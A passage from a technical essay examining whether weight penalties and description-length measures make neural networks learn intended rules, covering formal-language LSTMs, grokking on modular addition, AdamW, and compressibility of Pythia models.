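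The norm is a sum of the weights' absolute values, with each weight counting more if it has a larger effect on the output. If this sum is R, one can remove all but roughly R²/ε² connections and change the output by no more than about ε. The remaining network is small enough to turn into a circuit. To turn a circuit into a ResNet, one replaces AND with the minimum of two numbers and OR with the maximum. Going from circuit to ResNet and back can square the number of gates. If the best circuit has 1,000 gates, minimising the norm guarantees only a circuit of about a million gates, ignoring constants.

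When a computation repeats a step, circuit size can grow while program length doesn't, because a program contains the step once and a circuit needs new gates for each repetition. For example, computing parity means comparing bits two at a time, and each comparison takes four gates. A circuit for eight inputs therefore needs at most 28 gates, and each further input adds four, while the program stays the same length. Jacot expects small circuits to be a poor guide mainly when the best rule takes far more steps to run than its program has bits.

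A small circuit always implies a fairly short program, since listing 1,000 gates and their connections takes only about 21,500 bits. The reverse isn't true, because a program of a few hundred bits may run for longer than the age of the universe. The weight norm of a looped transformer doesn't account for this running time. For a learner with limited time, circuit size may well be the more realistic measure.

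Jacot's norm also favours smooth functions. A function that jumps from 0 to 1 at some threshold needs only a small circuit, but its norm is infinite. The norm also differs from ordinary weight decay. The version in the theorem is hard to differentiate, and nobody has yet proved the same result for a simpler version that training could use. For functions that are hard enough to approximate, averaging several of them gives a function that is not much more complex than they are. This property, known as convexity, often makes optimisation easier, but Jacot leaves a proof that gradient descent finds a small circuit to future work.

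### Short programs and intended behaviour

If the conditions of Musat's theorem held in practice, a weight penalty would favour low Kolmogorov complexity. The network would have to be looped, training would have to find the smallest weights, and the intended rule and its rivals would have to be long and differ greatly in length. This would establish premise 3 of the argument in the first section for that meaning of "simple". Premise 2, that natural abstractions are simple in the same sense, would remain open, and in the earlier tree-photograph example the penalty would still favour green pixels.

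The theorem is about program length, which can be very different from human description length. "Say whether there is a tree" is a short instruction because the listener already knows what a tree is. In a similar example from *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, the words "Text of Hamlet" are enough for a reader who has memorised the play or knows where to find a copy, and a short download command is enough for a computer with internet access. Without that knowledge or access, a reader needs the text itself, at best in compressed form. The paper therefore proposes measuring program length relative to all the information a learner already has.

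K(f) assumes a learner that has only a programming language. The smallest penalty for a looped network that recites *Hamlet* would be that of storing the whole compressed play. But if the training data also required the network to answer detailed questions about the play, it might have to store the text anyway, and reciting it would take few additional weights. How much an instruction that is short for people adds to a network's weight penalty can therefore depend on what else the network has to learn.

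## Formal languages: weight penalties against a description-length penalty

A *formal language* is a set of strings that follow an exact rule. The language aⁿbⁿ contains every run of a's followed by the same number of b's. Dyck-2 contains every correctly matched sequence of two kinds of brackets, such as ([]) but not ([)]. A person can state either rule in a sentence. But the rules cover strings of any length and the training data contain only short ones, so a network can fit all the data and still make errors on longer strings.

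For some of these languages, researchers can build a network by hand that follows the rule exactly, which they call a *golden* network. They can then check directly whether a penalty ranks it above the networks that training produces.

### A counter with three memory cells

Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, built a golden network for aⁿbⁿ. It is a *long short-term memory* network (LSTM), which reads one symbol at a time and stores a few numbers as its memory. Units called gates, with outputs between 0 and 1, set how much of the old memory to keep and how much of the new input to add. In the golden network, one memory cell goes up by 1 at every a and down by 1 at every b, so for any n, the string should end when the cell returns to zero.

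They then trained networks of the same size in 3,360 configurations, which differed in the amount of data, the weight penalty (L1, L2 or none), the random start and other settings. The best network had no weight penalty, but its training was stopped early, once its error on held-out strings stopped falling. The largest n in its training data was 21, and it handled every string up to n = 72. At n = 73 it began to accept strings with one b too few. Like the golden network, it had learned to count, but it seemed to lose part of the count along the way. Over all strings up to n = 1,500, it got 77.3% of the predictable symbols right, compared with 100% for the golden network.

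### Writing weights as fractions

To compare the two networks by description length, Lan and colleagues encode each weight as a fraction, with one bit for the sign followed by the numerator and the denominator. The code for a whole number is a 1 for each of its binary digits, then a 0, then the digits. The number 5, or 101 in binary, becomes 1110101, and the weight 2/5 takes 1 + 5 + 7 = 13 bits. A network's code contains the size of its memory and then all its weights. The MDL score is the length of this code plus the number of bits needed to encode the training strings with the network's predictions.

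In this code, the weight 1 takes 7 bits and 1/10 takes 13. The weight 0.02234 is smaller but takes 57 bits, because it is written as the fraction 1,117/50,000. An L2 penalty, by contrast, is about 20 times larger for 1/10 than for 0.02234.

The looped transformers needed a minimum weight size because a single small number can hold a lot of information, and Lan and colleagues object to weight norms for the same reason. A known trick stores a string of binary digits w₁, w₂, … in the single number Σ(2wᵢ + 1)/4^i. The string 101 becomes 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 55/64. Each further digit adds about 8 bits in the fraction code, but the number stays below 1. Lan and colleagues admit that gradient descent would probably never find such a weight, but ordinary overfitting also relies on needlessly specific values.

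For example, their training strings come from a process that ends the run of a's with probability 3/10 at each step. In a sample of 950 strings, the observed frequency could easily be 31/100. If a single weight held this probability, changing it from 3/10 to 31/100 would save about 1 bit in encoding the strings but add 12 bits to the encoding of the weight. The MDL score would favour 3/10, while an objective without a penalty would favour 31/100.

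### Why an L2 penalty favours a leaky counter

The golden LSTM needs gates that are fully open or fully closed. A gate's output approaches 1 as its input grows but never reaches it, so Lan and colleagues used weights of 127 and 254. The squares of the sixteen non-zero weights in the memory circuit add up to about 403,000. Near the best trained network, the lowest sum of squares they found for all the weights was about 420.

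A network can reduce its weight penalty by letting its memory leak. If the input to the gate that preserves the memory is 7 instead of 127, the squared weight falls from 16,129 to 49, and the gate still keeps 99.9% of the count at each step. After the 42 letters of the longest training string, 96% of the first a's contribution is left, so the two gates fit the training data almost equally well, and the penalty favors the one with the smaller weight. After the 3,000 letters of the longest test string, only about 7% is left.

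Lan and colleagues tried only λ = 0.1, 0.5 and 1, but a weaker L2 penalty would not have made the golden network score best. Another of their networks, trained without early stopping, had both a lower error on the training strings and far smaller weights, so it scores better than the golden network under an L2 penalty of any strength. A differently built network might still solve aⁿbⁿ exactly with smaller weights, so this doesn't rule out an exact solution that scores better than the trained network.

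The MDL score reverses the ranking, at about 3,920 for the golden network and 5,880 for the best trained one. The two fit the training strings almost equally well, so nearly all of the difference comes from the weights. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the trained network. Gradient descent produced its weights as long decimals, which Lan and colleagues converted to the nearest fraction with a denominator of at most 1,000. Coarser rounding would have shortened its code, with some loss of accuracy.

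Lan and colleagues also scored the networks around the golden one, along two random directions. With the L2 penalty, the best-scoring neighbour still got 99.87% of the predictable symbols right. With the L1 penalty, accuracy ranged from 100% at the weakest setting to 0% at the strongest. Under MDL, no neighbour scored better than the golden network, but almost any random step turns a weight of 0 or 127 into a long fraction, so this is weaker evidence than it looks. A deliberate step from 127 to 7 would save 8 bits per weight, so the fraction code also favours leaking, though much less than the L2 penalty does. Lan and colleagues concede that their search can't rule out an imperfect network with a better MDL score.

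### Six tasks and three ways of searching

In 2025 the same three researchers and two colleagues extended the comparison to six formal-language tasks, each with its own golden network. They started optimisation from the golden network and checked whether it stayed there or moved to a worse network under each penalty.

Two of the three experiments used a *genetic search*, which makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps those with the best scores. It doesn't need a smooth objective, so it can use the fraction code directly. The results below are for Dyck-2, when the search could change both the architecture and the weights. The gap is the difference between the network's test loss and the best possible loss.

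| Penalty | Gap from the optimum | Length of the network's code |
|---|---|---|
| MDL | 2.0% | 327 bits |
| L1 | 16.1% | 1,629 bits |
| L2 | 21.3% | 2,248 bits |

The code lengths in the last column are partly expected, since only the MDL search optimised for short code. The test gaps are more informative because none of the searches optimised them. Even the MDL search didn't reach a gap of zero, so improving its score apparently also meant losing some accuracy.

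When the search could change only the weights, the gaps were far smaller. This suggests that much of the damage came from letting the search add units and connections. Suppose ten units carry the same signal. Giving each a weight of 0.1 produces the same result as giving one of them a weight of 1, but the sum of squares falls from 1 to 0.1. The L1 penalty stays the same, while the fraction code grows from 7 bits to 130.

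The remaining experiment used gradient descent, which cannot minimize the fraction code's length because that length has no slope to follow. Starting from the golden networks, gradient descent drifted away from the exact solution under L1, under L2 and with no penalty. The LSTM for aⁿbⁿ drifts under L1 and L2 because its gates are so firmly open or shut that slightly shrinking a weight lowers the penalty and leaves the error practically unchanged. Without a penalty, training can still lower the error by fitting accidents of the sample, such as the 0.31 above.

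### Whose idea of a simple number?

An experiment that starts from the right answer tests which solutions an objective prefers, but not whether a search would find them. Lan and colleagues describe an evolutionary search from 2022 that minimised a description length from scratch. It found networks that are correct on strings of any length for aⁿbⁿ and for matched brackets of one kind, but failed on Dyck-2 because it wasn't powerful enough.

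The preference for the intended solution also comes partly from the building blocks. The golden networks of 2025 could use activation functions suited to the task. Suppose a network stores the open brackets as one whole number in base 3, with 1 for a round bracket and 2 for a square one. The remainder after division by 3 then shows which kind has to close next. A network with a unit that computes remainders can find this digit with a very short construction, while a network without one needs a longer construction. In Feldman's formulas, the connective "exactly one of the two" shortened the expression for parity in the same way.

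The fraction code involves a human choice too. Lan and colleagues say that a code should follow "an intuitive notion of simplicity", and 1/10 is a simple number to anyone who thinks in ratios. The binary format that computers use for weights can represent 1/8 exactly but not 1/10. A code that used 16 bits for every weight would give 1/10 and 0.02234 the same length. Lan and colleagues chose 127 over 128 for the golden network because it is two bits shorter per weight. That kind of tuning can't explain a difference of nearly 2,000 bits, but it shows that they designed the network with the code in mind.

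The strength of the penalty is easier to justify for MDL because the network and the data are both measured in bits, which makes λ = 1 the natural choice. An L1 or L2 penalty has no such natural choice, so a poor result may only mean that λ was poorly chosen. The dominance argument above rules out that explanation for one pair of LSTMs, but not for the six tasks.

These results are compatible with Musat's theorem, which links the smallest weight norm to program length only for very long programs. For a 327-bit program, which is tiny by comparison, the formula gives about 39 weights, but just reading the program out of Musat's grid would take about 200. Musat's networks also use ReLU units and attention that picks only the highest score, so unlike an LSTM's gates, they don't need huge weights to make a clean decision. The theorem also allows a network of any size, and the best solution in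 such a network may not resemble a three-cell counter.

### A code that gradient descent can follow

Genetic search works for networks with a few dozen weights but is hopeless for a language model, so a description-length penalty would have to be smooth to be of much use. Shaw and colleagues get there with a *variational* code. Each weight gets a probability distribution β instead of a single value, and the sender and receiver agree on a prior distribution α. The objective is

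KL(β ‖ α) − log₂ p(Y | X).

The first term, the average of log₂(β/α), is the number of bits needed to describe the weights. If a weight's exact value hardly matters, its β can be as broad as α, and the weight adds almost no bits. The second term is the length of the labels Y given the inputs X.

The prior is the adjustable mixture of bell curves mentioned earlier, shared by a group of weights. Weights get a small penalty if they cluster around a few common values. This removes some of the human choice in the fraction code, because 0.02234 gets as small a penalty as 1/10 if enough weights share it.

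Shaw and colleagues prove that the minimum of this objective is close to the shortest two-part code by constructing a transformer whose fixed weights act as an interpreter. They store the program in learned positions in front of the input. Positions that the program doesn't use keep their prior distribution and add nothing to the code length. Every layer has the same weights, so a longer running time doesn't lengthen the code. The code length for a program of |z| bits is therefore |z| bits plus a constant for the interpreter. As with any change of language, this constant can be larger than the number of bits by which the intended rule is shorter than a rival.

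The task on which training from random weights failed was parity, with longer sequences at test time than in training.

| Starting weights | Objective | Cost of the weights | Accuracy on longer sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Fit to the data only | not measured | 56.4% |
| Random | Variational code | 2.8 million bits | 60.4% |
| Hand-made | Variational code | 870 bits | 100% |

All three fitted the training data perfectly. The hand-made network was better on the objective by a factor of about 3,200. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy, so the description-length penalty barely helped.

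To find out why, Shaw and colleagues studied a two-layer network that only had to copy its input. Training from random weights fell short here too, and the mixture had collapsed into a single bell curve, whereas the hand-made solution used several narrow ones. Coding weights with one bell curve centred on zero amounts to an L2 penalty, so an objective designed to do better than a weight norm may have moved back towards one during training.

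In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018), Blier and Ollivier had already found that variational methods compressed data surprisingly poorly, even though they are designed to minimise code length. Other codes from the MDL literature did much better on the same kind of network. So part of those 2.8 million bits may reflect a poor way of measuring the trained network.

Shaw and colleagues also analysed alternatives in which the weights are restricted to a limited set of values and repeated in every layer, and the length of the stored program is chosen separately. With these measures, the cost stays close to |z|. Without them, it grows with the size of the whole network. They consider this fairly encouraging for methods that search over discrete prompts, which leave the interpreter's weights unchanged. However, that would mean giving up ordinary gradient descent on all the weights.

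A more modest approach smooths only the parameter count. *Kolmogorov–Arnold networks* have a learned function of one variable on each connection, and *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) trains them with a penalty on the expected number of active parameters, weighted by complexity. Each parameter has a gate, and gradient descent can adjust the probability that the gate is on. In a simplified case the objective reduces to the Bayesian information criterion, a standard formula that adds ½ log₂ n bits per parameter for n examples, or about 5 bits when n is 1,000. The paper describes this as a regulariser motivated by MDL, not a complete description-length code. Without a code for the values, the penalty is the same for a parameter of 1/10 as for one of 0.02234.

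In a code derived from the training procedure itself, the solutions that gradient descent finds are short almost by definition. Yang and colleagues prove that their prequential measure, up to a correction term, is at least the description length of the trained weights θ in this code. If training is deterministic, that length is −log T(θ | X), where T(θ | X) is the probability that training on the inputs X ends at θ. The hand-made parity network takes only 870 bits in Shaw and colleagues' code, but it would be extremely long in this one because ordinary training almost never arrives at it.

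## Modular addition and language models: what weight decay does in training

Ordinary training often finds an exact solution for addition modulo a prime number, though sometimes long after the network has memorised its training examples. Addition modulo 113 means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and taking the remainder after dividing by 113, so 50 + 80 gives 17.

In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained small transformers to fill in the missing cells of tables like this. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the input didn't show that 51 comes after 50. In the best-known run, the network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. It got nearly all of these cells right within 1,000 training steps, but its accuracy on the other half stayed close to chance until about step 100,000. It needed almost a million steps to fill in the table. Power and colleagues named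 this late generalisation *grokking*.

That run used no weight decay, although people often attribute grokking to it. Power and colleagues left it out to show how late generalisation can begin. Most of their other runs used weight decay, and it helped a lot. On a table for combining two shuffles of five objects, the network needed less than half as many examples with weight decay as with most other changes to training. Pulling the weights towards their random starting values instead of towards zero helped somewhat less, so small weights explain only part of the benefit.

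### Adding on five clocks

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues used weight decay to train a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, on about 3,800 of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It generalised after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), and they then worked out how it adds.

The network first turns the number a into a position on a circle, given by

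cos(wa) and sin(wa), with w = 2πk/113.

The whole number k is the frequency. If k is 1, the circle is like a clock face with 113 hours. If k is 14, adding 1 to the number moves the hand forward by 14 hours. The network does the same with b and combines the two positions using formulas from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).

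This moves the hand by both amounts. A full turn returns the hand to where it started, so the network never has to take a remainder. Finally, it scores each possible answer c as cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is correct.

With a single clock, even a small error could produce the wrong answer. For 50 + 80 and k = 1, the correct answer, 17, scores 1, but 16 and 18 both score 0.998. The network uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up their scores. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer scores about 2.6, because each clock gives high scores to different wrong answers.

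To test this explanation, Nanda and colleagues kept only these five frequencies in the network's output, and its error fell by 70%. When they instead removed the directions that carry the five frequencies just before the output, the network did worse than random guessing.

The network's outputs match the rule a person would name, `(a + b) % 113`, but it computes them differently. A person adds the numbers and subtracts 113 if the sum is too large, whereas the network never represents the sum as an ordinary number. It uses circles, much as a person does when adding five hours to ten o'clock, but no person would use five clocks whose hands jump by 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 hours. A clock with the hours in order has no advantage for the network, because multiplying every number by 14 modulo 113 only renames the symbols and leaves all the sums correct. A person can also use their method to add modulo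 114, which the network cannot do because it has no symbol for 113.

### Why the general solution needs smaller weights

The usual training error for such tasks, *cross-entropy*, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. Even when every answer is right, training can reduce this error by making the network's scores larger. That normally takes larger weights, whereas weight decay favours smaller ones. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) therefore compares solutions by their *efficiency*, meaning how large their scores are for a given weight norm. If a network contains both a memorising and a general mechanism, training with weight decay should gradually strengthen the more efficient one and weaken the other.

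Memorising becomes less efficient as the training set grows, because each new example has to be stored. A general mechanism already gives the right answer for new examples, so the norm of its weights can stay the same. The two-part code has the same trade-off. Listing the answers to 3,800 sums modulo 113 takes about 26,000 bits, while the length of the rule is fixed.

The phases that Nanda and colleagues observed fit this account. Their network memorised the data in the first 1,400 epochs. By epoch 9,400 it had built the clock mechanism and its sum of squared weights had fallen, but it still answered new pairs poorly. It then lost the memorised answers, the sum of squares fell sharply, and accuracy on new pairs jumped.

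Varma and colleagues also predicted a previously unreported effect. Below some critical number of examples, memorising should be more efficient than generalising, so a network that has already generalised should go back to memorising if its training continues on a small enough subset. Their experiments confirmed this effect, which they call *ungrokking*. It is strong evidence for their theory, and it also shows that weight decay doesn't always favour the general rule. Description length has a threshold too. At 8 bits per character, `(a+b)%113` takes 72 bits, which is more than a list of ten answers takes but less than a list of eleven. The two thresholds aren't necessarily similar.

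The norm can also select between methods that compute the same function. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) studied networks with one hidden layer of squaring units, trained on the complete addition table. The *margin* of such a network is the smallest lead that the correct answer has over the best wrong one. With a very weak penalty, the best weights are those with the largest margin for their norm. They proved that in all such solutions each unit uses a single frequency. Other weights can add correctly without this property, but they have a smaller margin for the same norm.

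This explains why the networks use waves instead of a more familiar method. It doesn't explain why Nanda and colleagues found only five frequencies, since the theorem's solutions use all 56. The proof also uses an unusual norm, based on the sum of the cubed lengths of the units' weight vectors. But the trained weights also showed waves in an experiment with ReLU units and an ordinary L2 penalty.

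### Drifting after the data are fitted

*The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) gives a small example using the two-weight network from the first section. The only training example is 1 + 1 = 2, and the weights start at (−1, 1). The error has the same slope for both weights, so training raises them equally and reaches about (0, 2) within ten steps. These weights fit the example by doubling the second input. Over the next few hundred steps, weight decay moves the weights along the line of perfect fits to about (1, 1), where the network adds its two inputs.

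Musat counts this as grokking because the test problems are additions. If the designers had wanted the network to double the second number, it would have been correct after ten steps and wrong a few hundred steps later, with the same training data and weight decay. The drift improves the network's behaviour only if the intended solution has the smaller norm.

Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025) prove in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* that this two-stage pattern is general. When weight decay λ is very small, the network first fits the data almost as if there were no decay. After a time of about 1/λ, it begins to drift through the solutions that fit, in the direction that reduces the L2 norm fastest. It may stop at a local minimum of the norm instead of the smallest norm overall. They stress that the result concerns only optimisation and doesn't imply better predictions on new data.

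Musat proves a similar result for squared error and applies it to addition modulo 37. In his simulation, the output weights always fit the training pairs perfectly, so training could only reduce the norm. The network still did no better than guessing on new pairs for 500 steps, then generalised perfectly after about 2,000, and its number representations formed circles. Norm minimisation alone can therefore produce both the general rule and the clock method, at least for a small network and squared error. Neither proof covers the cross-entropy loss that Nanda and colleagues used, because under that loss the weights grow forever without decay.

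A shrinking norm is a sign of progress only if that norm suits the intended rule. Kur, Rugina and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation*, study linear prediction with far more input features than examples, where the true rule uses only a few features. They construct a family of norms with an adjustable setting κ that lowers the norm of weights spread evenly over all the features. In the limit of large problems, the learner recovers the true rule exactly if κ is below 1 but does as badly as always predicting zero if κ is above 1, even though the training error goes to zero in both cases.

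### Grokking without weight decay

*Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) measures how often a network with 12,000 parameters groks addition modulo 10 after seeing 80% of the table.

| Weight decay | Runs that grokked | Average best accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 42% |
| 0.01 | 27% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 82% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 2% |

Weight decay is not strictly necessary, but a moderate amount helps greatly and too much prevents learning. The right strength depends on the set-up. Nanda and colleagues succeeded with a decay of 1.0, but their networks never grokked without weight decay or some other regularisation.

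*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) argues instead that weight decay helps mainly by keeping a network's output scores small enough for training to continue. Once a network has fitted the data, it can keep lowering the cross-entropy just by scaling up its weights. Eventually the remaining error is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and learning stops. The paper also describes a method that removes the part of each training step that only enlarges the weights. Networks trained this way generalise without the usual delay.

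If that is the whole explanation, something other than the penalty must select the general solution. But it can't be the whole explanation for Musat's simulation, where the norm was the only thing that changed the number representations. Weight decay probably has both effects, and an experiment that only switches it on and off can't separate them.

Boursier and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, grokking without weight decay occurs only in classification. However, *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* mentions earlier cases with squared error and no regularisation, and *Grokking in Linear Estimators* (2023) analyses a linear model that groks, in which adding weight decay shortens the delay. Part of the disagreement may be about definitions. A classifier can be trained with squared error, and its accuracy can jump when the error crosses a threshold, even if the error falls smoothly.

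According to the literature review in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026), Prakash and Martin found a late stage of training in which networks that had grokked lost the ability to generalise.

### AdamW is not an exact L2 penalty

In large networks, weight decay usually comes as part of *AdamW*, an optimiser that Loshchilov and Hutter introduced in 2017. The older optimiser Adam keeps two running averages for each weight: m, the average slope of the error, and v, the average squared slope. It moves the weight by η · m/√v, so weights with steep and shallow slopes take steps of similar size. If one adds an L2 penalty to the error, Adam divides the penalty's slope by √v as well, and weights with steep slopes shrink less. AdamW applies the decay separately:

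w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η · m/√v.

Every weight now shrinks by the same fraction, which is why people call the decay *decoupled*. But training no longer minimises the error plus a fixed multiple of the sum of squares.

Suppose the two-weight network has one training example, with inputs (1, 10) and answer 11. Plain gradient descent with a very small L2 penalty ends near the weights (0.11, 1.09), the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squares. The second weight's slope is always ten times the first's, but AdamW divides each slope by √v, which cancels the ten. Both weights therefore take identical steps, while the decay shrinks any difference between them. AdamW ends near (1, 1), the only perfect fit with equal weights, whose sum of squares is 2 instead of 1.2. For inputs (10, 1), the network trained with AdamW outputs about 11, and the one trained with the L2 penalty outputs about 2.2.

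A person would call AdamW's solution the simpler one here, but only because I chose an answer that equals the sum.

 

The grokking experiments of Power and Nanda used AdamW too, so theories based on the L2 norm describe them only approximately. Musat also notes, in the paper on looped transformers, that decoupling invalidates the usual interpretation of weight decay as a bell-curve prior over the weights. The first section used that prior to translate an L2 penalty into bits, so the translation doesn't apply to AdamW either.

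### Weights whose size doesn't matter

Language models also contain *normalisation layers*, which rescale a group of numbers to a standard size. If a weight matrix feeds directly into such a layer, making all its weights eight times larger doesn't change the model's output, because the layer divides the eight out. For these matrices, a smaller norm doesn't mean a simpler function.

Decay still affects how they learn. Rescaling such a matrix leaves the error unchanged, so the error's slope points at right angles to the weights. A step of length u at right angles to weights of length R adds u² to R², while decay removes about 2ηλR². The two effects balance when

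u/R = √(2ηλ).

The left side is roughly the angle, in radians, by which the weights turn at each step. With η = 0.001, a decay of 0.1 turns them about 0.8 degrees, and a decay of 3.2 turns them about 4.6 degrees. Multiplying the step size η by 32 instead would increase the angle by the same amount. For these weights, decay controls the speed of learning rather than penalizing complexity.

The transformer that Nanda and colleagues analysed had no normalisation layers, so the size of its weights affected its output. This makes it a cleaner test of the role of the weight norm, but less representative of language models.

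Weight decay can also affect the *rank* of a matrix product. Attention compares two positions in a text using the product of two learned matrices, and an L2 penalty applies to each matrix separately. Boursier and colleagues explain that, for a given product, the smallest possible value of half the sum of the two matrices' squared entries is the sum of the product's *singular values*, which measure its strength in each independent direction. Two directions of strength 1 have a sum of 2, while one direction of strength 1.41 has the same sum of squares but a sum of only 1.41. The penalty therefore favours products with few directions, or low rank.

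Boursier and colleagues tested this by reconstructing a 20 × 20 table of rank 3 from half of its entries. Their model quickly fitted those entries using many directions. Weight decay then shrank all but three of the directions towards zero, and the model filled in the missing entries correctly. An L2 penalty also pushes the products of weight matrices in attention towards low rank, although AdamW follows this penalty only approximately. With lower rank, attention compares texts along fewer directions, but a person may not be able to name them.

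### Strong decay when text is scarce

Language models are commonly trained with a weight decay of 0.1. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim et al., 2025) examines which settings work best when computing power is plentiful but text is limited, so that a model is trained on the same text many times. The best decay was 1.6 for a model with 300 million parameters and 16 passes through the text, and 3.2, or 32 times the usual value, for a model with 1.4 billion parameters and 8 passes. Without this adjustment, the larger model can look worse than the smaller one. With strong decay, the error on both training text and new text fell more slowly at first, but dropped quickly towards the end of training and finished lower.

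*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) finds that the best weight decay depends on the amount of distinct text and the amount of computation used in training. With 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of distinct text, a decay of 1.0 was best once training used more than 1.1 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. With 400 million tokens, it became best at 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, about 13 times as many. When there was enough text that the model read everything only once, stronger decay was worse at every amount of computation.

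This pattern fits the idea that decay mainly discourages memorising, since a model that reads each text once has less opportunity to memorise it. But strong decay also changes the speed of learning, and Kim and colleagues found that it allows a larger step size and more passes. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that another regulariser, hiding random parts of the text, helps further when added to strong decay.

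These studies support using weight decay against overfitting. But they measure only how well a model predicts new text of the same kind as its training text. Like the error bound in the first section, this measure can't distinguish the intended rule from a rival rule.

### Rules a person would recognise

The tables of Power and colleagues give the best evidence that weight decay leads to behaviour people would call natural. Their networks, trained with weight decay by default, completed tables for many rules that a person can state in one line, and generally needed more examples for rules that seem more complicated or less symmetrical.

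However, the networks learned "x/y if y is odd, otherwise x − y" modulo 97 but never generalised on x³ + xy² + y, which is shorter to write, even when trained on 95% of the table. Training ran for a limited number of steps, so this may be a failure of search, as with parity, rather than a sign that the general solution needs large weights.

Multiplication modulo 97, leaving out zero, has the same table as addition modulo 96 with the symbols renamed. Modulo 7, for example, 3² leaves remainder 2 and 3³ leaves remainder 6. The product of 2 and 6 is 12, which leaves remainder 5, as does 3⁵, so multiplying the numbers amounts to adding the exponents. Most people find multiplication harder, but the two tasks are identical for a network that receives arbitrary symbols. No penalty on its weights could reproduce the human preference for addition, which depends on what people already know about numbers.

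The evidence suggests that networks' internal methods differ from human ones. The addition experiments and theorems link smaller norms to waves, even where other weights would compute the same sums. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) cites studies that found similar features in large language models doing arithmetic, and says that there is still no precise explanation of why they emerge. Those models differ from Nanda's small transformer in almost every respect, including normalisation and training data. Networks may therefore converge on a common way of adding, as natural-abstraction arguments imply, but one that differs from the way people add.

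## Compressing language models: bits, flatness and parameter count

A language model with 6.9 billion weights takes up about 110 billion bits at 16 bits per weight. It contains less information than that, because many other weight settings would produce the same or nearly the same predictions. For example, scaling up the weights in a matrix that feeds into a normalisation layer doesn't change the predictions. A description of the model only has to specify one of these settings, so it can be shorter when there are more of them.

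If a fraction V of all settings is good enough, picking one out takes about log₂(1/V) bits. This is the same conversion from probability to code length as for the network prior, but here near matches count as well as exact ones.

### The local learning coefficient

Here "good enough" means that the loss (the error on the task) is within ε of its minimum. Let V(ε) be the share of weight settings near the trained ones that meet this standard. If the loss is a sufficiently smooth function of the weights, then for small ε

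V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the *local learning coefficient*, and the whole number m is its *multiplicity*, which matters less. In Sumio Watanabe's *singular learning theory*, λ is the measure of complexity. The table gives four small examples, with weights between −1 and 1 and ε equal to one millionth.

| Loss | Settings within ε of the minimum | λ | log₂(1/V) |
|---|---|---|---|
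| w₁² + w₂² | A disc of radius √ε | 1 | 20.3 bits |
| w₁², with w₂ free | A strip of width 2√ε | ½ | 10.0 bits |
| (w₁w₂)² | A thin cross along both axes | ½ (m = 2) | 7.0 bits |
| w⁴, a single weight | An interval of width 2ε^¼ | ¼ | 5.0 bits |

The disc has area πε, so its share shrinks in proportion to ε and λ is 1. The strip has a fixed length and a width proportional to √ε, so its λ is ½. In the last row, the loss is so flat near zero that even a weight of 0.03 is good enough.

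In a classical statistical model, all d parameters matter and the loss is bowl-shaped, so λ is d/2. This gives the ½ log₂ n bits per parameter in the Bayesian information criterion. A weight that has no effect adds nothing to λ, and a weight like the one in the last row counts as half a parameter.

λ also differs from flatness in the usual sense of low curvature. A loss of 100w² is a hundred times more curved than w², but λ is ½ for both. The steeper one needs 3.3 more bits whatever ε is, and this constant matters less and less as ε shrinks. Nor does λ follow the weight norm. If two weights in a row must multiply to 1, then (1, 1) and (8, ⅛) do the job equally well and λ is ½ at both, although the sum of squares is 2 for the first and about 64 for the second.

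### From volume to a two-part code

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) use this volume law in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* to extend the minimum description length principle to neural networks. In their setup, a sender and receiver know the architecture and agree on a finite list of the probability distributions it can produce. Each distribution's codeword has length equal to minus the logarithm of the share of weight space that approximately produces it.

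A finer list describes the data better but needs longer codewords. With n examples, an imprecision of ε adds about nε to the code for the data and λ log(1/ε) to the code for the model. In natural logarithms, the sum is smallest at ε = λ/n. Compared with a sender who already knows the true distribution, the message is then longer by

λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded remainder.

If two solutions fit the data equally well and their λ coefficients differ by ½, their code lengths differ by about 6.6 bits after 10,000 examples. A Bayesian learner would then favour the solution with the smaller λ by about 100 to 1, ignoring constant factors. If the solutions don't fit equally well, the preference can reverse as data accumulate. For example, a solution whose λ is smaller by 50 but whose loss is higher by 0.01 has the shorter total code only up to about 55,000 examples.

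The theorem assumes that the network can represent the true distribution exactly and that the examples are independent. Urdshals and colleagues call the independence assumption a severe weakness for language. As with the network prior, "simple" in their code comes close to meaning "probable beforehand" unless one checks it against a separate measure such as actual compression.

### Rounding the weights of Pythia

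For that check, Urdshals and colleagues tested models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of language models trained on the same text in the same order. Pythia includes saved copies (checkpoints) of each model from many stages of training.

Their main compression method was *quantization*, which rounds every weight to one of a limited number of evenly spaced values. For each checkpoint, they looked for the smallest number of values that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. That tolerance is generous, since a rise of 0.5 in natural logarithms lowers the typical probability of the correct next token by about 39%.

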